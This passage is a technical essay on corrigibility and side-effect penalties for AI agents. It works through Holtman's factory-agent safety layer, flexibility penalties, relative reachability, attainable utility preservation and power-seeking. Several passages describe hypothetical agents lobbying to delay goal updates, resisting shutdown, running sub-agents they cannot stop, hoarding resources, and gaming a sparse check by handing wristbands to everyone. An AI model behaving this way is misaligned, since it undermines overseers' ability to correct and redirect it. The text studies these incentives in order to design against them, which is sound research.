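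So the agent foresees the update as an event in the world, but plans as if it will keep its old goal afterwards. This limits the bets it will take. It would agree to give up the electric line if the update happened, since it sees no use for that line, but it would not stake a thousand petrol cars on the same event, because it would still count their loss under its old goal. Evaluators therefore need to include people's likely reactions in the simulated world, or they may miss both the lobbying and some of the agent's caution.

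### Why planning for the change brings back lobbying

If the agent took its future goal into account, it would service the electric line, because it would count the electric cars it could build later. But the same calculation would show how much it stands to lose from the update, and it could reduce that loss by lobbying.

Holtman tried a partial version, in which the agent receives only 90 per cent of the usual correction, so it takes some account of the new goal when it plans. The agent then chose the stoppable sub-agent, but it also gained a weak incentive to lobby.

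The factory example shows why the two effects occur together. Petrol production forever is worth 200 under the old payload, and electric production forever is worth 100 under the new one. With 90 per cent of the correction, the agent's future at the update is worth 100 + 0.9 × (200 − 100) = 190, which is nine tenths of the old value plus one tenth of the new. If the electric line were broken, the new value would be 0 and the total would be 180, so a working electric line is now worth 10 to the agent. But the update also leaves the agent 10 worse off, because its future would be worth 200 without the update.

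Giving the new goal a weight of 10 per cent is not enough to make the agent service the line. As of step 3, electric production from step 10 onwards is worth about 48, and a tenth of that doesn't cover the maintenance cost of 20. The agent would service the line only at a weight above about 42 per cent. But one step before the update, an agent with a lobbying power of 1 starts lobbying again at a weight of about 22 per cent, so no weight in this example would produce the maintenance without the lobbying. If one step of lobbying delays the update by five steps, the agent lobbies even at 10 per cent.

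Hudson's more recent design has the same limitation, although it works without a balancing term. It lets the agent refuse updates freely, and scores each action by the value it would have if the agent refused. The agent also gets a small bonus for accepting, so it accepts. It has no reason to use resources to prevent updates, but also none to prepare for them. This follows from Hudson's definition of corrigibility. A factory agent that serviced its electric line only because it expected an update would fail the definition, because it would stop if its goal were sure to survive.

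Hudson proves that the design does not reduce performance, but the theorem counts reward under the original goal only up to the first request for an update. Holtman's layered agent would also do well by that measure, because it builds petrol cars without a pause for six steps and its electric line breaks only after that request.

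## Restoring one neglected ability with a penalty term

Holtman's remedy is to add a flexibility penalty to the payload, a term that penalises the agent for losing the ability to serve some other goal. This gives the agent a reason to look after the electric line while its goal is still to build petrol cars. Under S1 the agent acts as if it will hold its current payload forever, so it now protects the electric line for the same reason it builds petrol cars.

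### The two versions of the penalty

In 2020, Holtman replaced the payload R_P with an improved one called R_PM:

R_PM(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) − 10,000, if V[R_E](x) < 5

R_PM(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′), otherwise

V[R_E](x) is the highest value that a permanent builder of electric cars could reach from the present state. The calculation sets both terminal signals, i and p, to R_E, so the result depends only on x, the rest of the world. If the electric line breaks permanently, V[R_E] falls to 0 and the agent loses 10,000 at every step from then on.

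The penalty measures what the factory could still achieve, so the condition of the machinery matters only if it affects that. A broken line that the agent could repair in one step would still be worth 90 to a builder of electric cars, so the agent could leave it broken without penalty.

The 2019 version, g_c, does the same job in the stop-button design, where pressing the button replaces the reward function N with S:

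g_c = −10,000 if V(S, Sx) < 5, and 0 otherwise

Designers add the penalty term g_c to N before they switch the agent on. In the 2020 design, the agent receives the penalty through the terminal with the rest of the payload, so people can recalibrate it later.

Holtman ran the 2020 maintenance test with three agents. In their traces, M is a maintenance step, X is the breakdown and 0 is an idle step.

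| Agent | First actions |
|---|---|
| Baseline agent, lobbying power 0.2 | ppMpp>p#eee… |
| Layered agent with R_P | pppppp#eeeX000… |
| Layered agent with R_PM | ppMppp#eeeeee… |

With R_PM, the agent stops for maintenance at step 3, accepts the update after step 6 and builds electric cars for the rest of the run. It prepares for the change as the baseline agent does, but without lobbying. The 2019 simulation, in which maintenance takes only one petrol car, gave the same result with g_c.

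The protection lasts only as long as the payload that contains it. Holtman considers people who change their minds a second time and go back to petrol cars. R_E has no penalty for losing the petrol line, so by S1 an agent with R_E would let that line decay. To keep the option of going back, people would have to include a matching penalty in R_E when they send it.

### Why the agent still does not lobby

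The update arrives after step 6 and the line breaks at step 10. By then R_E applies, so the penalty never occurs in the real factory. The agent services the line anyway because of how it computes the balancing term.

Suppose the agent skips the maintenance. When the update takes effect in step 7, the agent calculates V[R_PM], the value of keeping the old payload forever. Petrol production contributes 200. The line breaks at step 10, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the penalties from then on total 10,000 × 0.9³ ÷ 0.1 = 72,900, so V[R_PM] is 200 − 72,900 = −72,700. The balancing term brings the agent's total expectation to this figure, so the agent is penalised in step 7 for the breakdown, even though the old payload will no longer be in use when the line breaks.

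Valued from step 3, when the agent has to decide about the maintenance, this penalty comes to about 47,800. It would be the same if the update came after step 4, after step 8, or never, because in each case the agent counts penalties from step 10 onwards, some as real rewards and the rest through the balancing term. Lobbying can't change the total, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to lobby. The proofs of S1 and S2 lead to the same conclusion, since they hold for any payload and R_PM is a payload.

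This works only if the balancing term includes the penalty. If designers applied the penalty separately and left it out of V[p], an update after step 6 would cancel the penalty before the line broke, and the agent would skip the maintenance again. An agent whose line had already broken would have a reason to lobby for an earlier update, because it would lose another 10,000 with each step it waited.

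Because the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on timing, it services the line even if people never change the goal, and then it loses 20 with no benefit. The baseline agent would account for the probability of a change, but with R_PM, people have to judge that probability themselves when they choose the size of the penalty.

### The smallest penalty that works

Holtman used 10,000 without deriving it, and a far smaller penalty would have been enough. Let c be the reward that the agent gives up for maintenance, q the penalty per step, and d the number of steps between the maintenance and the first penalty. In a run without end, the agent services the line if the discounted penalties outweigh the sacrifice:

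q × γ^d ÷ (1 − γ) > c

In the 2020 factory, c is 20. The agent gives up that 20 in step 3 and first incurs the penalty in step 10, so d is 7. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step, discounted to step 3, totals 0.9⁷ ÷ 0.1, or about 4.78. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore 20 ÷ 4.78, or about 4.2 per step. If the penalty began in step 11 instead, it would need to be about 4.6 per step.

The result changes a great deal with the discount factor and the delay:

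| Case | Smallest sufficient penalty per step |
|---|---|
| Maintenance forfeits 20, breakdown 7 steps later, γ = 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Maintenance forfeits one petrol car, as in 2019 | 0.42 |
| As in the first row, but γ = 0.5 | 1,280 |
| As in the first row, but γ = 0.3 | 64,000 |
| As in the first row, but breakdown 81 steps later | 10,200 |

Even Holtman's penalty of 10,000 would fail in the row for γ = 0.3, where a very short-sighted agent gives little weight to a penalty seven steps away, and in the last row, where a patient agent gives little weight to one 81 steps away.

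*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem for any deterministic system with a set of failure states it should never enter. The paper proves that if failure follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe. The penalty it derives grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the agent's effective planning horizon.

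If designers don't know in advance how much production the maintenance will interrupt, they can base the penalty on the worst case. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) also uses the worst case, comparing the lowest possible value of staying safe with the value of actions that lead to an unsafe state. In the factory, the worst case is that keeping the electric line means giving up all petrol production, which is worth 200. A penalty of 200 ÷ 4.78, or about 42 per step, would make the agent keep the line even then. A higher penalty adds no protection as long as the breakdown comes seven steps after the chance to prevent it.

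An agent can also estimate the penalty while it learns. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies as safe as possible, in tasks that end and don't discount future rewards. They find that this penalty is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, multiplied by D ÷ C, where D is the longest time the task can be expected to take and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. The penalty must therefore be larger when the agent has less control.

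In their simplest example, each ordinary step has a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe end state is one step away. When actions always work as intended, C is 1 and D is 2, so the penalty has to exceed 2. With a smaller penalty, the agent heads for the unsafe state because it is closer. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent track the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and use the gap between them as the penalty. This could help in a factory whose designers don't know the figures in advance, although nobody appears to have combined it with Holtman's layer.

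### What goes wrong with a penalty that is too large

A penalty that is too small fails completely, so designers may want to choose a huge one, which in theory is harmless in some systems. Massiani and colleagues prove that once the penalty is large enough, increasing it doesn't change which policies are best. The agent still earns as much reward as it can without failing.

Holtman is less reassuring about a related term, the 10,000 penalty that the 2019 agent incurs if its reward function changes. He warns that a very high penalty, besides leading to spending on meteorite defences, helps extortionists. An attacker who threatens to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars will get them, even if the threat is barely credible.

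The flexibility penalty has the same weakness. Suppose somebody threatens to wreck the electric line permanently unless the agent hands over two petrol cars, which are worth 4 to it. With a penalty of 10,000 per step, losing the line would incur a total penalty of 100,000, so the agent hands over the cars if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 1 in 25,000. With a penalty of 5 per step, the total would be 50, and the agent hands them over only if it thinks the chance is above 8 per cent. Without the penalty, it wouldn't hand over the cars, but it wouldn't maintain the line either.

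These two accounts are compatible because they concern different situations. The proof by Massiani and colleagues covers states from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty. Meteorites and extortionists leave some risk whatever the agent does, and the agent can always spend a little more to reduce it. Massiani and colleagues also show that a penalty is a poor way to express a tolerable level of risk. In their example, an action that leads to failure earns the agent a reward of 1. At a discount factor of 0.1, the agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10, never takes it if the penalty is above 10, and is indifferent at exactly 10. No penalty reliably makes it take the action one time in ten, even if that would be the best policy within the risk limit people have set.

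It is better to base the penalty's size on the value of the ability itself. Electric production from step 10 onwards is worth about 48 as of step 3, and a penalty of 10 per step adds up to the same. With that penalty, the agent would give up as much as 48 to save the line, which is what people would want if they were certain to switch to electric cars before step 10. If they think a switch is only 50 per cent likely, they could set the penalty at 5, and the agent would still do the maintenance. At 40 per cent, the penalty would be 4 and the agent would skip the maintenance, as would an agent that weighed the odds correctly. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent would give up all its petrol production, if it had to, for a line that people may never use.

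People should set this probability as a fixed number in the payload. If the agent updated it from its own forecasts, the agent could reduce the penalty by making the switch less likely, which would give it a new reason to lobby.

Large penalties also make learning harder. Massiani and colleagues warn that they can cause poor exploration and numerical problems when an agent has to approximate its values, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid world with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. The agent fell into the lava more often with small penalties and took longer to settle on a policy with large ones.

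A trained agent may also fail to learn the behavior the penalty is meant to produce. In the discussion below *New paper*, Holtman's online announcement of the 2019 design, one commenter considered this the hardest problem for correction terms and penalties of this kind. Holtman replied that he would rather add the layer after training, but did not know whether this could be done for a neural network. The commenter objected that such a network may be too opaque to modify in this way, and could already act dangerously during training. The factory calculations avoid this learning problem because they assume an agent that computes its values exactly.

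### What the threshold protects

The threshold of 5 sets how much of the ability the agent has to keep, and it is very low. A fully working electric line that runs forever is worth 100, and one step of its production is worth 10. A line that could build ten electric cars immediately and then break down would pass, as would one that could build only one car per step forever, because both are worth 10. R_PM would therefore allow the agent to scrap nine tenths of the electric line for parts to build one more petrol car.

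A higher threshold protects more and takes effect earlier. Suppose people raise it to 50. If the agent skips the maintenance at step 3, the line has six steps of production left at step 4, worth about 47 to a builder of electric cars. The penalty therefore starts at step 4 instead of step 10, and the smallest sufficient penalty falls from 4.2 to about 2.2 per step. But raising the threshold above 90 at step 3 wouldn't help, because the line needs a step of maintenance then and nobody could get more than 90 out of it.

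The low threshold fits Holtman's purpose for g_c. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, and Holtman added a sixth, that the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need to make shutdown behaviour "minimally successful". An agent could satisfy the other five in its own decisions and still be unable to carry out a shutdown properly because it had let that equipment decay.

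The sixth requirement conflicts slightly with the fifth, under which the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal. An agent that gives up a petrol car to protect the electric line builds fewer petrol cars than it could. Holtman accepts this as an exception. He also limits his claim that g_c meets the sixth requirement to worlds that are not actively hostile, since an agent can't maintain equipment that somebody else is determined to destroy.

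### Sub-agents that build cars, and sub-agents that build engines

The same penalty changes which sub-agents the factory agent builds. Without g_c, the layered agent was indifferent between a second petrol line that it could stop and one that it couldn't. Holtman found that with g_c, the agent built the one it could stop, and the update still arrived after step 6.

The agent chooses the stoppable line because it avoids the penalty. After the update, a factory with an unstoppable line would score −10 per step, or −100 over an endless run, far below the threshold of 5. A factory with a stoppable line would lose 10 in the first step, while the stop signal took effect, and earn 10 in every later step, for a value of 80.

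However, the agent still sends the stop signal only after the update, and raising the threshold wouldn't solve this. Running the second line keeps the factory's value at 80 even if the line can be stopped, so a threshold above 80 would penalise the agent for running the line at all, long before the update.

The penalty doesn't apply to a sub-agent that builds only petrol engines. S ignores engines, so an unstoppable engine line doesn't reduce the electric line's value of 100.

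Holtman suggests adding a clause that penalises the agent for any sub-agent it has created and cannot stop. This would require definitions of "created" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible, which can be difficult to write. In his example, the agent founds and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, which then go into the agent's cars. After a shutdown command, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear that it has the right to disband the club or to stop the members from founding another with their own money. Holtman proposes property rights as a starting point, so that "stop" would apply only to what the agent owns.

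With the 2020 design, people no longer need to foresee every harmful activity, because they can send a payload that names the engine line and rewards the agent for stopping it. But this helps only if the agent can still stop the line, for example by taking it apart.

### A compensation that weakens safety

Reducing the balancing term also makes the agent choose the stoppable sub-agent, but it brings back lobbying. When Holtman scaled the term to 90 per cent, the agent lobbied in two steps, and the update arrived after step 8 instead of step 6.

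Both effects follow from one calculation. Let V_N be the value of keeping the old goal forever, V_S the value of the new one, and k the share of the balancing term that the agent receives. At the update, the agent gets k(V_N − V_S) and goes on to earn V_S, so its future is worth:

V_S + k(V_N − V_S) = kV_N + (1 − k)V_S

Without the update, its future would be worth V_N. The update therefore makes the agent worse off by:

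V_N − [kV_N + (1 − k)V_S] = (1 − k)(V_N − V_S)

With the full balancing term, k is 1 and the loss is zero. If k is any smaller, the agent has a motive to delay the update whenever the old goal is worth more than the new one.

In the sub-agent example, V_S is 80 with a stoppable line and −100 with an unstoppable one. At k = 0.9, a tenth of this difference counts, so the agent prefers the stoppable line by 18. But the second line also doubles petrol production, which raises V_N from 200 to 400, so the agent loses 0.1 × (400 − 80) = 32 at the update. One step before the update, an agent with a lobbying power of 1 could postpone this loss by a step. That would reduce the loss by about 2.9, more than the 2 it would lose by building one fewer petrol car.

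The danger is greater in the 2020 design, where people can send any payload through the terminal. If the new goal is worth more than the old one, the agent gains from the update instead of losing, so it has a motive to enter the payload itself. For an agent with one petrol line, a payload worth a million would raise the value of its future from 200 to 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,180.

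## Keeping an agent able to serve many possible future goals

The penalty in R_PM protects only the ability to build electric cars. If people later wanted the factory to make paperclips, they might find that the agent had already scrapped the machines it would need. Holtman therefore proposes a more general payload, R_PF, that can protect many goals at once:

R_PF(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) + Σ Cᵢ(V[Rᵢ](x)), summed over every goal Rᵢ in F

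F is a set of payloads that people might send later. V[Rᵢ](x) is the best value still reachable for goal Rᵢ, and the function Cᵢ turns it into a penalty. R_PM is the special case in which F contains only R_E. R_PF is itself a payload, so the proofs of S1 and S2 apply to it without changes.

### Which goals, and what kind of penalty

Holtman suggests that F could span many products, or even activities beyond running a factory, but leaves the choice to the people who write the payload. F protects the most equipment when its goals rely on different machines. If F already includes making electric cars, adding electric vans protects little more, because both need the battery line. Adding paperclips would protect different machines.

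Each value is calculated as if the agent will pursue only one goal from now on. A single stock of steel therefore counts in full towards cars, vans and paperclips, although the factory can use it only once. If people might want two products at once, F needs to include a goal that rewards both. The goals in F should also be plain task rewards, without flexibility penalties. Otherwise the definition could be circular, with the petrol payload's penalty depending on the electric payload's value and the electric payload's penalty depending on the petrol payload's value.

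The penalty can take the form of a floor, like the one in R_PM, where the agent loses a fixed amount q in every step in which the value is too low:

Cᵢ(v) = −q if v < fᵢ, and 0 otherwise

It can also be graded, so that the agent loses more as the value falls further:

Cᵢ(v) = −hᵢ × (fᵢ − v) if v < fᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A sensible choice for hᵢ is a fixed number equal to the probability that people will switch to goal i in any one step. The penalty for a step is then roughly the expected loss from a switch in that step.

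People can revise F and the penalties through the terminal, and the balancing term removes the agent's reason to resist. But the agent doesn't prepare for a revision, just as it doesn't prepare for a new task. If people plan to add vans to F next month, the agent may still sell the van tools today. Starting with a broad F and removing goals later is therefore safer than adding each goal when somebody thinks of it.

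### Three goals and two production plans

Suppose F contains electric cars, vans and paperclips. The agent can keep its general-purpose tools and build ten petrol cars per step, or convert the tools permanently for petrol cars and build 13. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the conversion takes no time and leaves these values:

| | General tools | Converted tools |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol reward per step | 20 | 26 |
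| Value for electric cars | 100 | 70 |
| Value for vans | 80 | 20 |
| Value for paperclips | 60 | 60 |

Conversion earns 6 more per step, so an agent without a flexibility penalty converts. The next table gives the reward per step after several kinds of penalty. For the graded penalties, fᵢ is the value with general tools, and hᵢ is the same for all three goals.

| Penalty | General tools | Converted tools | Agent's choice |
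|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 26 | Convert |
| 10 for each goal below a floor of 15 | 20 | 26 | Convert |
| 10 for each goal below a floor of 50 | 20 | 16 | Keep |
| Graded, 5% chance of each switch | 20 | 21.5 | Convert |
| Graded, 10% chance of each switch | 20 | 17 | Keep |

With the floor at 50, conversion fails only because of vans, so the agent would have converted the tools if people had left vans out of F. With the graded penalty, the total loss of value is 90, so conversion is not worthwhile if the chance of each switch exceeds 6 ÷ 90, or about 6.7 per cent.

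Under a floor penalty, the agent can scrap the remaining van tools without further penalty once the value for vans has fallen below the floor. A graded penalty keeps growing, so it still protects what is left. But it also lets the agent trade away an ability bit by bit whenever each bit is worth slightly less than the extra petrol cars. A floor is better for people who need a definite minimum, such as enough working equipment for a safe shutdown.

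### Relative reachability

R_PF resembles penalties that other researchers had developed to stop agents from damaging their surroundings. An early approach penalized the agent if it could no longer return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this penalty is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. If a task requires one irreversible action, the penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid others.

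Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the current state, s, with a baseline state, s′, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum covers every state y, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; y) measures how easily the agent can get from s to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, shrinks with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if no route exists. Ignoring travel time, an action that cuts off three of ten otherwise reachable states has a penalty of 0.3. The agent subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a weight, from its task reward.

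Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner. They scored agents from 0 for the unsafe route to 1 for the slightly longer safe one. An agent without a penalty scored 0, as did one penalized for losing access to the baseline state. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

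The baseline state mattered as much as the formula. In a sushi restaurant, agents that compared the present with the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it was irreversible. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted solved this problem but created another. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. Comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing for only the latest step, a baseline called stepwise inaction, solved both problems.

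### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency*, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), introduced stepwise inaction as part of a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, and each action incurs a penalty for changing the agent's ability to pursue them:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

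R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value, for auxiliary goal i, of taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose two goals are worth 10 and 30 after doing nothing, and 5 and 33 after some action. The penalty is 5 + 3 = 8 and the scale is 10 + 30 = 40, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.13.

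The gain of 3 counts in the same way as the loss of 5. Turner and colleagues chose this because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that expects to be switched off could increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by preventing the shutdown.

The tests of AUP used five grid worlds and 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. Depending on the world, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. An AUP agent that could predict the delayed effects of its actions avoided all five. Relative reachability, run with a baseline in which the agent never acted, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Versions of AUP that penalised only losses, or that had no model for predicting delayed effects, failed the off-switch test.

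As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid the damage, even though none of them described it. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. The penalty's weight, λ, still had to be chosen carefully. Reaching the target ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty equalled the scale it was divided by, and the agent earned 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

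In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, the AUP agent caused 28 per cent of the side effects in the best of four tasks and about 75 per cent in the worst. In a task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39 per cent of the side effects and earned 111 per cent of the reward. In another, it caused 63 per cent of the side effects and earned less reward. Increasing the penalty's weight fivefold made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving.

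### Rewards for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason much closer to Holtman's. Damage matters, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. They give the agent an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown next task. If every action has a predictable result, this reward is:

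r(s) = β × D(s) × Σ P(i) × γ^nᵢ

P(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter.

This agent also took the sushi, because a future task might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start, and replaced nᵢ with the larger of the agent's own number of steps and the reference agent's. If the customer would have eaten the sushi had the agent done nothing, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

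The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In the last two columns, the agent has to collect coins without pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins, 2 boxes | Coins, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
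| Future tasks, exact values, reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned values, reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Krakovna and colleagues also found a gap in stepwise inaction. In their example, an agent has to open its front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing results in a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted does give it a reason, but that comparison had earlier led an agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

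### Why these methods would neglect the electric line

*Be Considerate* (2021) and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) both observe that all these methods measure what the agent itself can still do. The methods' designers mainly use a loss of ability as a sign that the agent has damaged its surroundings. Holtman instead wants to preserve the ability itself, and says that R_PF is meant to keep the agent's sensors and actuators flexible, not necessarily to protect the wider environment.

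In the maintenance example, suppose designers gave the factory agent AUP with a single auxiliary goal, the number of electric cars. At step 3, doing nothing leaves that goal with a value of about 42, because the line will break at step 10. Maintenance raises the value to 90, so AUP would penalise it for the change of 48. AUP would not penalise a step of petrol production, because the line would break either way.

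Relative reachability would penalise neither doing the maintenance nor skipping it. The same is true of the penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which averages only the losses across several goals but still compares each action with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noticed the weakness of this comparison in 2018. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

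A flexibility penalty should therefore count only losses, and measure them from a fixed level instead of from what would happen by default. R_PF does this with either kind of penalty. But an agent with R_PF may also take the sushi. If people decide to sell the van tools while vans are still in F, the agent has a reason to obstruct the sale. S2 doesn't prevent this because it covers only signals from the terminal. People should therefore send a payload without vans before they sell the tools.

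### When keeping options open becomes gathering power

An agent that can serve many goals is, by one formal definition, a powerful agent. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the power that an agent has in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the best value the agent could reach for goal R, and E averages over a chosen distribution of goals. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescales the result so it stays finite as γ approaches 1. An action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

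R_PF has the same components. If each Cᵢ were a reward that grew with V[Rᵢ] without limit, the sum would be a weighted total of best achievable values, and the agent would in effect be rewarded for power over the goals in F. Suppose owning a neighbouring warehouse full of steel would raise the value of each of the three goals by a tenth, or by 24 in total. With a reward of 0.05 per unit of value, the agent would earn an extra 1.2 in every later step, worth about 11 over an endless run. It would give up five petrol cars to get a warehouse that its task doesn't need, and could then look for more warehouses to acquire.

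This is the strongest objection to preserving flexibility in general, but fitting the definition of seeking power doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Servicing the electric line also counts as seeking power if electric cars are among the goals, and people want the agent to do it. An agent that satisfies S1 will use the line for whatever payload arrives, so people benefit from the power it keeps. But if the safety layer fails, an agent that nobody can redirect will have those same resources, which is a reason to preserve no more than people are likely to need.

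Penalties that stop at a fixed level achieve much of this. Once the value of a goal has reached fᵢ, the agent gains nothing by raising it further, so the warehouse is worth nothing to it. However, uncertainty can bring the incentive back, so a floor limits hoarding only if the penalty is modest. With a very large penalty, the agent would give up much of its production to stockpile spare van tools against an unlikely flood, as in Holtman's warning about meteorites.

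People could also cap the value of each goal and penalise the agent when a value rises above its cap. But if people themselves enlarge the factory, a simple cap gives the agent a reason to undo their work. AUP avoids this by penalising only changes that the agent's own action causes. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can hinder an agent from making desirable changes, and in the factory it would discourage maintenance. A payload could combine the two ideas by setting a floor for each goal and penalising the agent for any action that raises a value above that of a fully working factory. The agent could then restore the electric line without penalty but would incur one for the warehouse.

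Keeping F small is another possible reply, but modest floors with modest penalties seem a better defence, because they limit how much the agent keeps without leaving whole abilities unprotected. A small F can help because POWER depends heavily on the goals in the average. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Similarly, an F that contains only electric cars gives the agent no reason to collect wire for paperclips. But money, electricity and floor space help with almost any goal, so even one entry in F can be a reason to accumulate them. And if people leave a goal out of F, the agent may destroy the ability to serve it, as the van example showed.

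### Computing the values, and getting them wrong

An agent using R_PF has to solve a separate planning problem for every goal in F, in addition to those for the balancing term. Relative reachability takes even more computation because it compares all pairs of states, and a world with 1,000 states has a million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, but in SafeLife the agent still used about a fifth of its five million training steps to learn the values for a single goal.

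Learned values make the protection less reliable. In the world with two boxes, the future-task agent never trapped a box when it used exact values, but with learned values it trapped about one every two episodes. More goals don't necessarily help, although adding auxiliary goals in the grid worlds had reduced side effects without harming the task. The results for four and eight goals in SafeLife surprised Turner and colleagues, who think explaining them will require a better understanding of the learned values.

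Floors are especially sensitive to such errors. If F contains 20 goals and each estimate has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly falling below its floor, at least one will do so in 64 per cent of steps, and the agent will give up production needlessly. Overestimates are more dangerous, because the agent can lose an ability without penalty, and a planner that compares many plans tends to pick those whose values it overestimates. The estimates are likely to be worst for products the factory has never built. People could set each floor somewhat higher than they need, and occasionally send the van payload for a few steps to count how many vans the agent can actually build.

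Researchers have started to put limits on the damage from learning errors. Nayebi proves such a limit for a design that includes a form of AUP among its ranked objectives. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three weaknesses of the original AUP: it requires a value function for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent does harm. They replace the value functions with any scores overseers can provide. While the agent runs, they raise λ after a bad outcome and lower it after a good one. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of bad outcomes closely matched their target.

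Their method would not be enough to protect the electric line. It limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but a line that breaks once stays broken. It also relies on a default action that is safe enough to fall back on, but in the factory, doing nothing at step 3 lets the line break.

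## Choosing a different layer when compensation is not enough

A flexibility penalty can make the factory agent service its electric line, but under S1 the agent will still install petrol equipment at step 6 and never use it. People who want an agent to account for a coming change need a layer with a different guarantee.

The alternatives can be compared by how well the agent still does its task, whether it maintains what people will need after a change, whether it avoids wasting effort on futures that will not happen, and whether it does all this without interfering in the people's decision.

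### Rewarding what would have happened

Armstrong and O'Rourke explain two alternatives with their robot that gave every concert guest a wristband. Half of the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance matches their true age group two thirds of the time. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one or ask for ID, and a human later checks 1 per cent of the guests. The rewards are:

- −1 for asking for ID
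- −1 if a human check shows that the robot's decision was wrong
- +1 for serving a guest with a wristband, and −1 for serving a guest without one.

The robot's expected reward is about 0.5 per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, but 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, because a human catches the mistake only once in 200 guests.

The first remedy is the policy counterfactual. It replaces the real event, that a guest has a wristband, with an imagined one, that the guest would have a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. The reward becomes:

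R = I × R₀ + (1 − I) × R₁

I is the probability of the event under the imagined default policy, given what the agent has learned about the starting state. R₀ is the reward if the event would have happened under that policy, and R₁ is the reward if it would not have. Always asking for ID would be a poor policy in practice, with an expected reward of −1 per guest, but the robot only has to imagine it.

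In the imagined case, only adults get wristbands, so the reward for a drink depends on the guest's age. Serving someone who looks like an adult earns 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33, with or without a wristband. Extra wristbands no longer earn reward, and each one risks a penalty. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

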